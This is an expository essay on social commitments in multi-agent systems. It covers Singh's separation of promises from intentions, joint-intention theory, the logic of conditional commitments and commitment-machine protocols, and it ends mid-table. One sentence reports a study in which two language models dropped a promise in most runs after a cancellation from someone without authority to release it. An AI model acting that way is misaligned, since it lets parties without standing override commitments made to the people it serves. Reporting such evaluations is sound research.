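# Intentions and Commitments as Coordination Tools in Multi-Agent Systems: The Work of Singh and Winikoff

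## From an agent's intentions to commitments between agents, 1987–1997

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs that act for different people or organisations and interact to get things done. Their interactions can be described by the promises they create. If a shop's program tells a customer's program that it will send a camera once the customer pays, the shop now owes the customer something, and computer scientists call that relation a social commitment. Munindar Singh, of North Carolina State University, separated this idea in 1991 from the older one of an agent sticking to its own plans. He later modelled it formally and, with Pınar Yolum, used it to build rules of interaction. Michael Winikoff, then at RMIT University in Melbourne, took up the subject in the mid-2000s as a programming problem. He repaired parts of Yolum and Singh's scheme and worked out how to run it on agents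 on separate machines. Singh and Winikoff had no joint programme, but later authors cite them together because Winikoff built on Yolum and Singh's work.

The problem behind this work arises, for example, when a traveller's program has to book a room through a hotel's program and pay through a bank's, and a different firm wrote each one. No program can give orders to the others or look inside them to see what they are about to do, but the trip only works if each can count on the rest.

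Each of these programs is an agent, which decides for itself what to do on somebody's behalf. In his lecture slides *Commitments for Business Processes*, Singh adds that an agent has a lasting identity and starts activities of its own, unlike a spreadsheet, which waits for someone to type. The traveller's, the hotel's and the bank's agents belong to an open system, in which different parties build and run the agents, agents may join or leave, and their internals stay private. An online marketplace is an everyday example, since sellers come and go and keep their code private. The agents also need a protocol, which specifies how agents in given roles may interact. In a shop, for example, the customer asks the price and accepts it, the shopkeeper hands over the goods, and the customer pays.

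In *Commitments and conventions*, a 1993 survey of the field, Jennings gave engineering reasons why putting one controller in charge fails even among friendly agents. Keeping the controller informed of everything would swamp the communication lines, and if it broke down the other agents would be useless. In an open system, an agent such as the hotel would also not obey the controller.

That leaves each agent to predict what the others will do, and watching them is an unreliable way to do it. In one of Jennings's examples, a robot sees a second robot heading for exit 2 and therefore picks exit 1, but the second robot was only fetching something near exit 2 and meant to leave by exit 1. In another example, from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree. In one version they run because it has started to rain, and in the other they are dancers following choreography.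 The two scenes look identical from outside, but only the dancers are coordinating. Jennings concluded that researchers should study coordination through the agents' mental states, and many of his colleagues were already doing so, starting with intentions.

### What an intention does for one agent

In this literature, an intention is a course of action or an outcome that a single agent has settled on and tends to stick with. A perfectly rational agent could presumably reconsider everything at every moment, so it needs explaining why agents should have intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an explanation during the 1980s, most fully in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. As Jennings sets it out, agents have limited time to think, so at some point they must stop weighing options and aim for one. An agent that has settled on the nine o'clock train to Leeds,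 for example, can plan the rest of its day around that train, and so can anyone who hopes to meet it there. The agent also has a definite problem to work on, which is how to reach the station by nine. Singh (1991) concluded from this, in *On the Commitments and Precommitments of Limited Agents*, that such commitment is appropriate only for agents with a limited capacity to reason.

Programmers turned this picture into software. A BDI agent has beliefs (what its data currently indicate about the world), desires or goals (what it is trying to bring about) and intentions (what it has settled on doing), and it picks plans in response to events. A satnav built this way would be a modest example. It might have the belief that a bridge is open, the goal of getting the driver home and the intention to follow the route over the bridge. If a closure notice arrived, it would pick another route. Rao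 and Georgeff (1995) described a more ambitious system, OASIS, which managed air traffic and was then being tested at Sydney airport.

How stubborn should an intention be? Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), answered by spelling out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their building block is the persistent goal. In the slightly revised version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, gave the same year, an agent x has p as a persistent goal, for a reason q, when

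PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here ◇p means "p is true now or at some later point", □¬p means "p is false from now on", and UNTIL(a, b) means "b stays true until a becomes true". The agent x believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason for wanting it, q, no longer holds. For the traveller's agent, let p be "the traveller has a room in Leeds" and q be "the traveller is going to Leeds". Even if the agent finds a cheaper hotel in York, it keeps trying to get a room in Leeds until it believes that the traveller has one, that none will ever be available, or that the traveller is no longer going.

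An intention to do an action is then a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. The belief condition rules out accidental success. If a bug in the agent's code books the room, the agent has not carried out an intention to book it.

This definition concerns only x's own beliefs. If x wrongly believes that Leeds is full, x may drop the goal without involving any other agent. This does little harm when an agent acts alone.

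### From one agent to a team

Levesque and colleagues asked what changes when several agents act together, and used a convoy of two cars to show that individual intentions are not enough. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he drops his goal as impossible, and nothing stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. The convoy can also break up through a misunderstanding, as when B pulls over with engine trouble and A drives on, thinking that B now knows the way.

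A natural repair is to treat the team as one large agent and replace "belief" with "mutual belief" in the old definition, but this fails when one driver learns something privately. Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. If only driver A has learned that the shared goal is impossible, he must give it up, but the definition keeps it in place until the drivers mutually believe that it is impossible.

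Levesque and colleagues therefore weakened what team members may assume about each other. A member has a "weak goal" that p if it still wants p, or if it believes that p has come true or never will and wants the team to mutually believe this. The team has a joint persistent goal when its members mutually believe that p is false and that they all want it. They must then keep mutually believing that each has the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for wanting it no longer holds. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to have done some action together.

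They derived a theorem about communication from this. A member who privately discovers that the goal is impossible drops it but acquires a new persistent goal, which is to make the discovery mutually believed. So A has to signal before he speeds off. The paper suggests that this is why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since each party must be able to show the other that it has done what it agreed to do. The result depends on the stated assumption that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually, which sets aside the case in which they cannot communicate.

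Jennings thought Cohen and Levesque had conflated the pledge to do something with the rules for reconsidering that pledge. He called the pledges commitments and the rules conventions, and proposed that every coordination mechanism ultimately reduces to commitments and conventions. Commitments make agents predictable enough for others to plan around. Conventions stop agents from pursuing hopeless plans by specifying when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then, including whom to tell. Separating the two lets a designer change the convention without changing the commitment. For example, one convention might let an agent drop a goal only when it is unachievable, while another might let it drop the goal whenever a better one turns up.

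To support the thesis, Jennings recast in these terms some prominent techniques that do not explicitly use commitments, such as giving agents fixed organisational roles or having them plan together. The thesis is bold but perhaps too easy to confirm, since nearly any orderly behaviour fits a loose enough notion of commitment. Jennings still counted commitments among an agent's mental states.

### Singh separates the promise from the plan

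Singh had begun to doubt that approach some years earlier. *Group Intentions* (Singh, 1990) describes groups that plainly act together although their members do not share the group's aim. A house-building team intends to put the roof on after the walls, but the wall crew moves on to its next job and may not care about the roof. An army may include drafted pacifists or enemy spies without its intentions changing much. In a large corporation, most employees could not name most of the others, let alone hold beliefs about what they believe.

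The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, where Singh spent the summer of 1991, published his memo *Social and psychological commitments in multiagent systems*. Singh (1991) argued that AI had been using the word "commitment" for two different things. A psychological commitment is an agent's internal persistence in its own intentions or beliefs, and Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal is a worked-out example. A social commitment is a public relation in which one agent owes another an outcome. Singh granted that the two are related, but he argued that theorists must not conflate them and that existing theories of group intention had run into trouble by neglecting social commitments.

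In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an essay looking back over some twenty years, Singh traces the idea of commitments to the standard operating procedures of organisations. A paramedic nurse who gives a collapsed patient the recommended dose of nitrates has done the right thing even if the patient dies, because we judge the nurse by what a member in that role owes the organisation. This led Singh to think of commitments from a member to the organisation, and then of commitments between agents generally.

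A social commitment therefore has a direction, and Singh used the vocabulary of debt for its two ends. The debtor is the agent that owes the outcome, and the creditor is the agent to which the debtor owes it. The debt need not be money. Nor need the creditor be the one who benefits: if a shipper promises a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the creditor is the merchant. Each commitment also has a context, the group or institution within which it holds and which judges disputes about it. For a sale on eBay the context is eBay, which might penalise a seller who never ships. (Singh later made these parts into a formal definition.)

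The shift from an agent's intentions to commitments between agents is larger than it looks. Planning software of the 1970s followed a policy of "least commitment", keeping as many options open for as long as it could, because every commitment limits what a single agent can do later. When one agent commits to another, the agent receiving the commitment, called the creditor, wants the other's options to be limited in this way.

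According to Singh, AI researchers resisted the idea, and early support came from Cristiano Castelfranchi, who drew on social psychology. Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that social relations do not reduce to mental states. One agent's commitment to another differs from an individual commitment that several agents happen to share. Suppose two neighbours each intend to clear the snow from the drive between their houses. Even if both know this, neither owes the other anything. If one has promised the other to do it, the other is entitled to complain when the snow is still there, and that entitlement cannot be derived from what each of them wanted. Singh (1999) accepted this conclusion in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, but Castelfranchi tied commitments more closely to the two parties' goals and knowledge than Singh did, and they continued to argue about this.

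### An overbooked flight and an endless stack of beliefs

An agent can have commitments without the matching goals, and the most telling example is an overbooked flight. An airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats has a commitment to each of the 120 passengers. But, as Singh points out, it could not have the goal of boarding them all, because it knows there are only 100 seats. In the logic that Levesque and colleagues used, this follows directly, since an agent's goals must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. The airline is not deceiving anyone, as it may firmly believe, on past evidence, that no more than 100 people will turn up. If that belief is correct, it will break no promise. If more people turn up, it compensates those it leaves behind and still gains on average from overbooking.

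One could reply that the airline's real commitment is to carry each passenger or pay compensation, and that it does have this goal. But this makes the commitment match the goal only by rewriting the promise to fit the airline's plans, and every other promise that goes beyond its maker's plans would need the same revision. Passengers might also have understood the promise differently. Conversely, an agent can have a goal without having promised anyone to achieve it. Singh concedes that a commitment is more likely to be effective if its debtor has the corresponding goal, but this is about which promises succeed and does not make a promise a goal.

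Singh argues that a commitment can exist without mutual belief. This answers a possible defence of joint intentions, that a promise is a mutual belief between two agents rather than one agent's goal. In his example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to keep her from taking up another offer, and Alessia suspects this. They have no mutual belief that Bianca will supply the camera, and possibly neither of them believes it. Yet the offer stands, and Alessia can file a complaint based on it, which she could not do if the commitment consisted of that mutual belief.

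Suppose instead that both are sincere and the mutual belief holds. Mutual belief requires infinitely many levels of belief about each other's beliefs, and it fails if any level fails. If Alessia comes to think that, at the hundredth level, Bianca might no longer believe that Alessia expects the camera, the mutual belief no longer holds, but Bianca still has to send the camera.

Worse, agents who communicate by message generally cannot build the stack at all. Suppose Bianca writes that she will ship the camera. She does not know whether the message has arrived, so Alessia acknowledges it. But the acknowledgement may not arrive either, so Alessia cannot be sure Bianca knows she got the message. If Bianca acknowledges the acknowledgement, she cannot be sure that this reply arrived. Each message adds a layer, but its own arrival is uncertain, so no finite exchange can complete the stack. Joseph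 Halpern and Yoram Moses proved the general result in 1984, for systems in which messages may be lost or take an uncertain time to arrive. Singh was already using it to argue against joint intentions in 1990. Jennings, who did not oppose joint intentions, cited it as an example of the theoretical shortcomings that separated the models from working systems.

Singh also accuses AI researchers of hiding how difficult it is to attain mutual belief. He says their programs treated a single message as enough to establish it, and their theoretical papers mostly did not mention the problem. This is a little harsh on Levesque and colleagues, who stated in print that they were assuming mutual belief could be attained, though the difficulty of attaining it on a network remains.

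Singh's definition of a social commitment does not require mutual belief. He argues that a professor who offers a student a research assistantship by letter is committed once the letter is mailed, well before any mutual belief could form. If the letter gets lost, the professor can avoid honoring the commitment, but only because nobody else knows about it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove that the commitment held. Because a commitment can exist without its creditor knowing about it, agents still have to find out what they owe each other.

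### What shared goals are good for

The joint-intention side's argument about what happens when things go wrong is better than any argument about definitions. In the convoy example, if A has only a social commitment to lead B home and finds that he cannot do it, he has failed B and B has a claim against him, but B is still lost. If they have a joint intention, A also has the goal of telling B, who can then stop and look at a map. Teammates who care about the outcome have reason to help in ways that nobody specified beforehand.

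Jennings had some practical evidence for this. In his model of "joint responsibility", agents commit to an agreed plan as well as to the shared goal. They re-examine the plan if it will not produce the intended result, if they cannot carry it out, or if someone has carried it out badly. He applied the model to managing electricity transport and reported high degrees of coordination even in the most unpredictable situations.

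This is a good argument about teams, and Singh's reply only partly answers it. Singh replied that informing the other members is a convention that suits only some groups, so it doesn't belong in the definition of a group's intention. Where a group needs the convention, its members can adopt it as another commitment. In Singh's slides, two sellers form a "virtual enterprise" whose commitments include giving notice of changes. That works if somebody foresees the need, whereas agents who share the goal can cope with some cases that nobody foresaw.

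The electricity agents had a designer who could give them all the same conventions, but nobody can do that for the traveller, the hotel and the bank. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) objects on these grounds to defining the meaning of messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. He argues that when agents are autonomous and built differently, there is no uniform way to determine what they believe or intend. The bank can tell whether the hotel took the booking and had a room, but not whether the hotel's agent shares the goal of a pleasant trip to Leeds.

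## Singh's model of social commitments, 1999–2012

Since the bank cannot inspect the hotel's goals, any account of what the hotel owes has to rest on things the bank can check. In his 1999 ontology, a catalogue of the parts of a commitment and of what agents can do with one, Singh defined a commitment as a relation among three agents and a condition:

c = C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, G is the context group and p is the condition that x owes. When the context is obvious, C(x, y, p) is enough. The condition is a state of affairs, so a courier who owes "the parcel is in Leeds" may use a van or a train. The commitment also has a name, c, which lets agents refer to it and lets one commitment be about another.

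The context group also counts as an agent. It can have commitments to others and be owed them, and it keeps its identity as members come and go, like a club. Singh criticized earlier writers for treating context only as a source of exceptions (you must lend your friend the car unless he is drunk) and leaving out the group.

### Six operations and an order for valves

*Agents for Process Coherence in Virtual Enterprises* (Jain, Aparicio and Singh, 1999) gives an example from manufacturing. Hot Air Bros., which assembles parts for air conditioners, orders 20 valves at $40 each from Valvano & Co., for delivery by 11 a.m. on 19 November. Once Valvano agrees, it becomes the debtor and Hot Air becomes the creditor, and p is the condition that the 20 valves have arrived by the deadline. The ontology allows six operations on this commitment.

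| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | How it could happen here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor, or the context by giving the debtor a role | Valvano agrees to the order |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor | The valves arrive on time |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, subject to the group's policies | Valvano withdraws after an earthquake shuts its plant |
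| Release | Ends it without success or failure | The creditor or the context | Hot Air no longer wants the valves |
| Delegate | Makes another agent the debtor | The new debtor or the context | A second valve maker takes over the order |
| Assign | Makes another agent the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context | Hot Air passes its claim to another assembler |

Agents perform most of these operations just by saying so. Discharge is different, because Valvano cannot fulfil its commitment to Hot Air by announcing that it has done so, unless it had committed to make an announcement. The list omits violation because it happens when a commitment's condition fails, not when an agent performs an operation. In the example, the valves do not arrive on time, so Hot Air sends a reminder. Valvano then delivers them, and Hot Air deducts a late fee from the payment.

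The debtor can end a commitment early by cancelling it, and the creditor or context can do so by releasing the debtor. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the release rule to grade six language models. Two of the models dropped a promise in over 80% of runs when only a colleague of the creditor had cancelled it.

The rule for delegation was less settled. In the 1999 ontology, the new debtor or the context delegates a commitment, whereas Jain and colleagues let the original debtor or the context do it. If Valvano can delegate, it can make a rival the debtor without the rival's consent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are autonomous. The ontology's rule avoids this problem. Neither rule requires the creditor's consent, though, and Hot Air might have good reasons for wanting its valves from Valvano. Any protection for Hot Air would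 have to come from the group's policies.

### Revocable promises, judged from outside

Singh assumed that commitments are generally revocable, and that the terms for revoking them matter as much as the terms for satisfying them. In traditional database software, a commitment is final once made, which he thought far too rigid for companies whose plants may shut down and whose customers may change their minds. But if agents could revoke commitments arbitrarily, the commitments would be useless to anyone planning around them.

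Singh let each group set a cancellation policy. If the policy is "false", the debtor can never cancel, and if it is "true", the debtor can cancel whenever it likes. Most interesting policies set conditions, such as letting Hot Air cancel its promise to pay only if Valvano has cancelled its promise to deliver.

Singh also assumed that whether a debtor has kept a commitment depends on the facts, not on any agent's opinion of them. A promise to make the sky green differs from a promise to make the sky appear green to the creditor. The second promise concerns a mental state, but whether the creditor is in that state is still a matter of fact. In his 2012 essay, Singh gives a more ordinary example, in which a trustworthy friend promises him a ride to the airport and never turns up. The friend may have forgotten or had an emergency, and we may well forgive him, but he has violated the commitment,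 and we can say so without knowing anything about his beliefs or goals.

The third assumption is that what a commitment is (its semantics) differs from how agents use it (its pragmatics). Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh had proposed in 1995 that when one party owes another an action, the creditor must prefer that the action happen. Singh agreed that creditors usually prefer it, but he kept the preference out of the definition because a creditor who doesn't want the action can normally release the debtor. He compared the proposal to a rule that a statement can be true only if somebody believes it false, which is a poor definition of truth but a sensible guide to which truths are worth mentioning.

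The same separation keeps a debtor's private methods out of its commitments. A merchant that has committed to supply a particular cello string on payment still has to decide whether to send the oldest one in stock or the one nearest the ladder. Singh argues that such details do not belong in the commitment, because the customer could never check them and a new merchant would have to track the age of its stock just to take part.

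### Spheres of commitment

An agent usually takes on several commitments at once, as when it becomes a seller in a marketplace. Singh uses the term "sphere of commitment" for a group of agents together with its roles and the commitments that go with each role.

Jain and colleagues distinguish abstract spheres, which describe roles, from concrete ones, in which actual agents fill those roles. In their example, a manager program holds three abstract spheres for buying and selling, labelled "on time", "cheap" and "high quality". Hot Air asks the manager to find a valve seller. The manager asks Valvano to play the seller in the "on time" sphere, Valvano agrees, and the manager creates the concrete sphere. The two firms then communicate directly. To take a role, an agent must certify that it has the necessary resources, abilities and spare capacity, and that it accepts all the role's commitments.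 Jain and colleagues built a prototype on IBM's Agent Builder Environment, a toolkit for rule-based agents. For simplicity, they assumed that all the agents use the same vocabulary for valves and hoses.

The commitments that come with a role are mostly what Singh calls metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. A seller that joins a group commits to the group to respond to orders in a certain way, and each order then creates an ordinary commitment, such as one to supply 20 valves. A metacommitment can also cover what happens when something goes wrong. If Valvano discontinues the agreed valve, for example, it may have to commit to supplying a superior model at the same price.

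Singh defined the layering precisely by assigning an order to each expression and commitment. An expression has order 0 if it refers to no commitment, and order i + 1 if the highest-order commitment it refers to has order i. A commitment has the same order as its condition. So a promise to supply valves has order 0, and a promise to make such promises on request has order 1.

A rule about creating, cancelling or otherwise operating on commitments is a social policy. Suppose agent x commits to do whatever anyone in its group asks. If this is only x's personal habit, x can give it up and nobody has a complaint. If x's role requires it, x owes the policy to the group:

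C(x, G, G, "whenever a member y asks x for p, x creates C(x, y, G, p)")

The group G appears twice because it is both the creditor and the context. A policy that members owe in this way is a norm of the group. (By 2012 Singh preferred to say "norm" for the shared rules and to keep "policy" for an agent's private way of deciding.)

Roles can clash, as when a manager's staff includes his son. Sometimes the commitments of one role override those of the other. In other cases the agent can escape a role's commitments only by giving up the role or leaving the group. Singh says such commitments "flow down" to whoever holds the role.

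### Pledges, oughts and obligations

Singh hoped that this one relation could replace a whole shelf of concepts from ethics and law. A pledge is an explicit commitment, meaning that at least one of the agents represents it, so that it can come up in their messages:

P(x, y, G, p) := there is a c such that c = C(x, y, G, p) and c is explicit

"Ought" takes a little more work. Deontic logic, the formal study of duty and permission, traditionally treats it as absolute: x ought to do p, full stop. Singh thought that an ought always holds within some group, and defined it as a commitment that a member owes to the group itself:

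O(x, G, p) means that x belongs to G and there is a commitment c = C(x, G, G, p) with a cancellation policy of "false".

The member cannot cancel, delegate or assign such a commitment. The group can release the member from it, which is how the model allows exceptions.

Changing a commitment's settings gives other social concepts. In a taboo, every member has an implicit order-0 commitment to the group to avoid something. A convention is also implicit, but it has a higher order and creates further commitments when it applies. If Andy accidentally damages a car in a car park, he might repair it because he pledged to when he borrowed it, because a convention requires it, or because he believes that good people fix what they break. The first two reasons are commitments, but the third may be only a private policy that leads him to make a commitment.

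Singh treated legal relations in the same way, following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Hot Air's claim on Valvano for valves is the same relation as Valvano's commitment to Hot Air to supply them. A legal power over a party is a commitment by the context to change that party's commitments on request, as when a court transfers property because a claimant was entitled to ask for it.

This approach is appealingly economical, but in 1999 it depended entirely on a relation that Singh had not formally defined. He had listed who can do what to a commitment, but left for later the conditions under which C(x, y, G, p) is true.

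Singh grants that an active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation, one that an agent owes to another agent, but he sees four differences between commitments and obligations. Agents can delegate, assign and release commitments. A commitment also includes its organisational context. Obligations have moral connotations that commitments lack. Finally, a commitment arises from something its debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation.

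The last difference is the most important for autonomous agents, and the 1999 ontology doesn't fully preserve it. In that ontology, the context can create a commitment by putting an agent in a role. This is harmless if the agent agreed to the role, as Valvano did, but commitments that come with a role the agent didn't choose look a lot like imposed obligations. Singh's example of a group with fixed roles is a caste society, which assigns them at birth, and he remarked that most multi-agent systems then in use were similar.

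### Promises with an "if"

The early definition had no separate place for a condition, although most business promises are conditional. In the later form, conditional commitments are basic. CC(x, y, q, p) means x is committed to y to bring about p if q becomes true, and the unconditional C(x, y, p) is the special case in which q is trivially true.

Suppose a merchant commits to sending a customer a camera if the customer pays. Payment detaches the commitment, so the merchant now owes the camera outright. Delivery discharges the commitment. If the customer pays and the camera never arrives, the merchant has violated it. The merchant could also send the camera before being paid, which would discharge the commitment before it was detached.

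Singh also revived the distinction between practical and dialectical commitments, which he thought researchers on agents had lost. A practical commitment is a promise to bring something about, while a dialectical commitment is a claim that something is true, like one made in an argument, which the speaker need not believe. A broker who quotes a share price to a trader is usually claiming that the share last traded at that price, but a merchant who quotes the price of a camera is offering to sell it. Convention determines which kind of commitment a quote creates and how long it lasts. A supplier's quote to another business may hold for 30 days and an airline's fare for a minute.

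In 2008 Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, finally said when a commitment holds. His model has a line of moments and a standard, D, which lists what each debtor stands committed to, towards each creditor, at each moment and under each condition. Write ‖p‖ for the set of moments at which p is true. Then, for a dialectical commitment,

CC(x, y, q, p) holds at moment t if and only if ‖p‖ is in the list D(t, x, y, ‖q‖)

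For a practical commitment, the list contains sets of periods that end with p coming true, because the commitment is to bring p about. Logics of duty and belief usually rely on sets of possible worlds, and in those logics an agent is automatically committed to anything that is bound to be true. Singh used a list to rule that out, since nobody still owes what has already happened. The list let him choose his rules of inference one at a time, and he proved that each rule matches a particular restriction on the list.

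Among the rules he adopted are these (leaving out x and y, which stay the same):

- Discharge: if p is true, CC(q, p) no longer holds.
- Partial detach: if CC(q and r, p) holds and q is true, then CC(r, p) holds. If a pharmacy commits to deliver medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription, then once she has shown the prescription, it is committed to deliver if she pays.
- Nonvacuity: CC(q, p) cannot hold if q already entails p. A promise that the light will be on if it is on promises nothing.

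None of the rules Singh lists guarantees that a debtor will keep its commitments, so the logic allows commitments to be broken.

Singh rejected the rule that a conditional commitment disappears once its condition comes true. Suppose the customer has paid. By the detach rule, the merchant is now committed to send the camera under the condition "true". Because "true" always holds, the rejected rule would delete this commitment too, and the merchant would owe nothing as soon as the customer paid. Singh pointed out that earlier formalisms, including one by Yolum and himself, had used this rule alongside detachment. He allowed it as a bookkeeping shortcut for dropping the old conditional commitment once the unconditional one has replaced it.

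Combining commitments also raises a timing problem. A merchant who commits to sending goods and also commits to sending a warranty should be committed to sending both, but in this logic that means sending both at the same moment. One remedy is to use conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the goods have been sent". Many applications also need specific times and durations, which Singh left for future work.

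Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance had raised a different objection to conditional commitments in 2006. An agent that has promised to pay on receiving some goods could try to avoid receiving them. Singh replied that the agent would hardly have made the promise unless it wanted the goods, and that some promises ought to work this way. A vendor who promises a refund if it fails should try not to fail. This seems right, though it means that a customer who wants the merchant to accept payment needs a separate promise that it will.

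### Does a promise need accepting?

Castelfranchi required more of the creditor than Singh did. In his account, the creditor has the promised condition as a goal, both parties mutually know this, and the creditor commits to accepting the commitment. In 1999, Singh wondered where this would end if accepting one commitment required making another. In Singh's model, the debtor creates a commitment by declaring it, given suitable circumstances and conventions.

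Ordinary shopping supports Singh's view that an offer can exist before the customer accepts it. For example, a merchant makes an offer, and the customer says nothing for a week and then buys. She never accepts the offer as a separate step, but it is valid all week. If acceptance were required, the offer would not exist until the parties had completed an exchange of messages, and there would be no description of the week in between. Singh argues that this period matters because the merchant is bound if the customer takes up the offer. Counting her silence as acceptance would erase the difference between an offer she has accepted and one she hasn't.

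Castelfranchi worried that if an agent can create a commitment just by declaring it, a threat would count as one. The agent could "commit" to harming somebody, and the victim would become the creditor of the harm. If the creditor had to accept the commitment, the victim would refuse. The worry also applies to ordinary promises, because they are hard to separate from threats. Castelfranchi and Guerini later argued that a conditional promise meant to influence someone always comes with a threat, often a covert one. For example, promising a child a trip to the cinema if he does his homework implies that he won't go if he doesn't.

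Singh replied that refusing the commitment would not stop a malicious agent from doing the harm. The creditor could instead make a threat of its own, ignore the commitment, or assume a misunderstanding and release the debtor. Acceptance does not keep out unwelcome commitments either. Suppose Alessia, the president of an organisation, promises all its members that she will punish the treasurer if the treasurer embezzles funds. Bob accepts this along with everybody else and later becomes treasurer, so he is now a creditor of a promise to punish him if he embezzles.

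Bob's case also shows a gap in Singh's account. A creditor may release a debtor, so if Bob embezzled, he could try to release Alessia from her commitment to punish him. The organisation would need a release policy that prevents this. It is also still odd to say that a threatener owes the victim the harm, since the victim usually can't cancel the threat by saying "never mind". Singh accepts this oddity to keep his definition neutral about whether anybody benefits.

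His best argument is that one-sided commitments can express acceptance when somebody wants it. Suppose Alessia and Bob plan to exchange goods for payment tomorrow, but Alessia wants Bob's answer today. Her proposal is

CC(Alessia, Bob, CC(Bob, Alessia, goods, pay), goods)

In words, Alessia's commitment is "if you commit to pay on receiving the goods, I will send them". If Bob makes that commitment, he detaches Alessia's and she must send the goods. Their arrival detaches Bob's commitment, and he must pay. If Bob never answers, Alessia's offer stands, but she doesn't have to send the goods. The inner commitment serves as acceptance, and a designer can leave it out where a plain offer is enough. If every commitment needed acceptance, a designer could not write a plain offer. In the 2008 paper, Singh was more conciliatory, saying that Castelfranchi's requirement suits some applications and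 not others.

### The tsunami and the better price

Singh also held that a debtor can cancel a commitment at will, whereas he took Castelfranchi to see cancellation as more constrained. In Singh's model, a debtor who cancels may still have to face consequences, and the context decides what they are.

In one of Singh's examples, a merchant on eBay cancels an order because a tsunami has destroyed the manufacturing plant, and refunds the customer. In another, the merchant cancels because it can now get a higher price. The merchant, as debtor, performs the same operation in both cases. The marketplace can declare the first cancellation legitimate and penalise the second by revoking the merchant's credentials or pursuing fraud charges in court. If it doesn't penalise the second, Singh says, either its designers made a mistake or the customer was unwise to join it and rely on such a merchant.

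This relies heavily on the context, which has to find out why the merchant cancelled. A motive is as private as any other goal, and a merchant who wanted a better price could blame the tsunami. The marketplace can check whether the plant flooded, whether the refund arrived, and perhaps whether the same goods reappeared at a higher price. Its rules therefore have to depend on facts like these to work in an open system.

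This is in some tension with the 1999 ontology, in which a policy of "false" makes a commitment irrevocable. The two positions are compatible if "irrevocable" means that cancelling never excuses the debtor. A merchant can refuse to send the camera under any policy, but the group can continue to treat the refusal as a breach.

Singh explained why he would not simply block bad cancellations by using Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's distinction between regimentation, which makes bad behaviour impossible, and regulation, which leaves it possible but attaches consequences to it. Requiring the creditor's consent before a debtor can cancel would be regimentation. He complained that software engineers tend to favour regimentation because they are used to building every part of a system themselves and want to force each module to behave correctly. He thought it could be appropriate when one engineer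 builds a cooperative system for one party, though commitments then add little because the agents cannot break them. In an open system, the engineer can specify what the agents' messages commit them to, but has to leave each agent's design and behaviour to its owner.

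## Protocols built from commitments, 1999–2004

Protocol designers mostly drew finite state machines, which gave engineers no way to specify what each message commits an agent to. A finite state machine is a diagram of numbered states, with an arrow out of each state for every message that an agent may send there. The messages are only labels, and the diagram doesn't record why one comes before another.

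Yolum and Singh used a protocol for buying software and documents online to show the trouble this causes. *NetBill Security and Transaction Protocol* (Cox, Tygar and Sirbu, 1995) had described a system of small payments in which a customer pays if and only if her purchase arrives intact. Yolum and Singh left out the banks and kept six messages. The customer requests a quote, the merchant quotes a price, and the customer accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods in encrypted form, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the key that unlocks the goods. As a finite state machine, this protocol is a single path through seven states.

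In ordinary shops, a sale can depart from the diagram and still serve its purpose. A merchant might advertise by sending a quote that nobody requested. A customer who trusts the merchant, or is in a hurry, might accept before hearing the price. The merchant might send the goods first and hope to be paid, or the customer might ask a bank to pay. A designer can add arrows to the diagram, but only for foreseen cases, and an agent that receives an unlisted message cannot tell from the diagram whether the sale can still go ahead. Winikoff, Liu and Harland (2005), in *Enhancing Commitment Machines*, called such protocols brittle and built on Yolum and Singh's alternative.

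### Meanings in place of a script

Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines* (2001), kept the messages and dropped the fixed order. A commitment machine has three parts, written ⟨M, Δ, F⟩:

- M is a finite set of meanings. Each meaning describes a situation by the facts and commitments that hold in it.
- Δ is a set of actions, each paired with its effect.
- F is the part of M in which the interaction may end.

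The designer draws no arrows. An action with effect e can take the machine from meaning q to meaning r exactly when

(q ∧ e) ⊢ r

which means that r follows logically from q and e together. Three rules, which put the life cycle of a commitment into a form that a program can apply, settle what happens to the commitments:

1. When p becomes true, C(x, y, p) ends.
2. When q becomes true, CC(x, y, q, p) ends and C(x, y, p) takes its place.
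3. When p becomes true before q does, CC(x, y, q, p) ends and nothing takes its place.

Under the third rule, getting a receipt before paying doesn't make a customer owe money, since she never promised to pay.

In NetBill, MR is the merchant and CT is the customer. The facts are "request", "goods", "pay" and "receipt". Each becomes true when the agent responsible sends the matching message.

| Action | Who performs it | Fact it makes true | Commitments it creates |
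|---|---|---|---|
| Request a quote | CT | request | None |
| Send a quote | MR | None | CC(MR, CT, accept, goods) and CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| Accept | CT | None | CC(CT, MR, goods, pay) |
| Send the goods | MR | goods | CC(MR, CT, pay, receipt) |
| Pay | CT | pay | None |
| Send the receipt | MR | receipt | None |

"Accept" in the second row is shorthand for the customer's commitment, CC(CT, MR, goods, pay). So the merchant's quote means "if you commit to pay on receiving the goods, I will send them", which is the proposal Alessia made to Bob.

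### Two ways to sell a program

In the ordinary sale, the agents start with no facts and no commitments and send all six messages.

| Step | Facts | Commitments in force |
|---|---|---|
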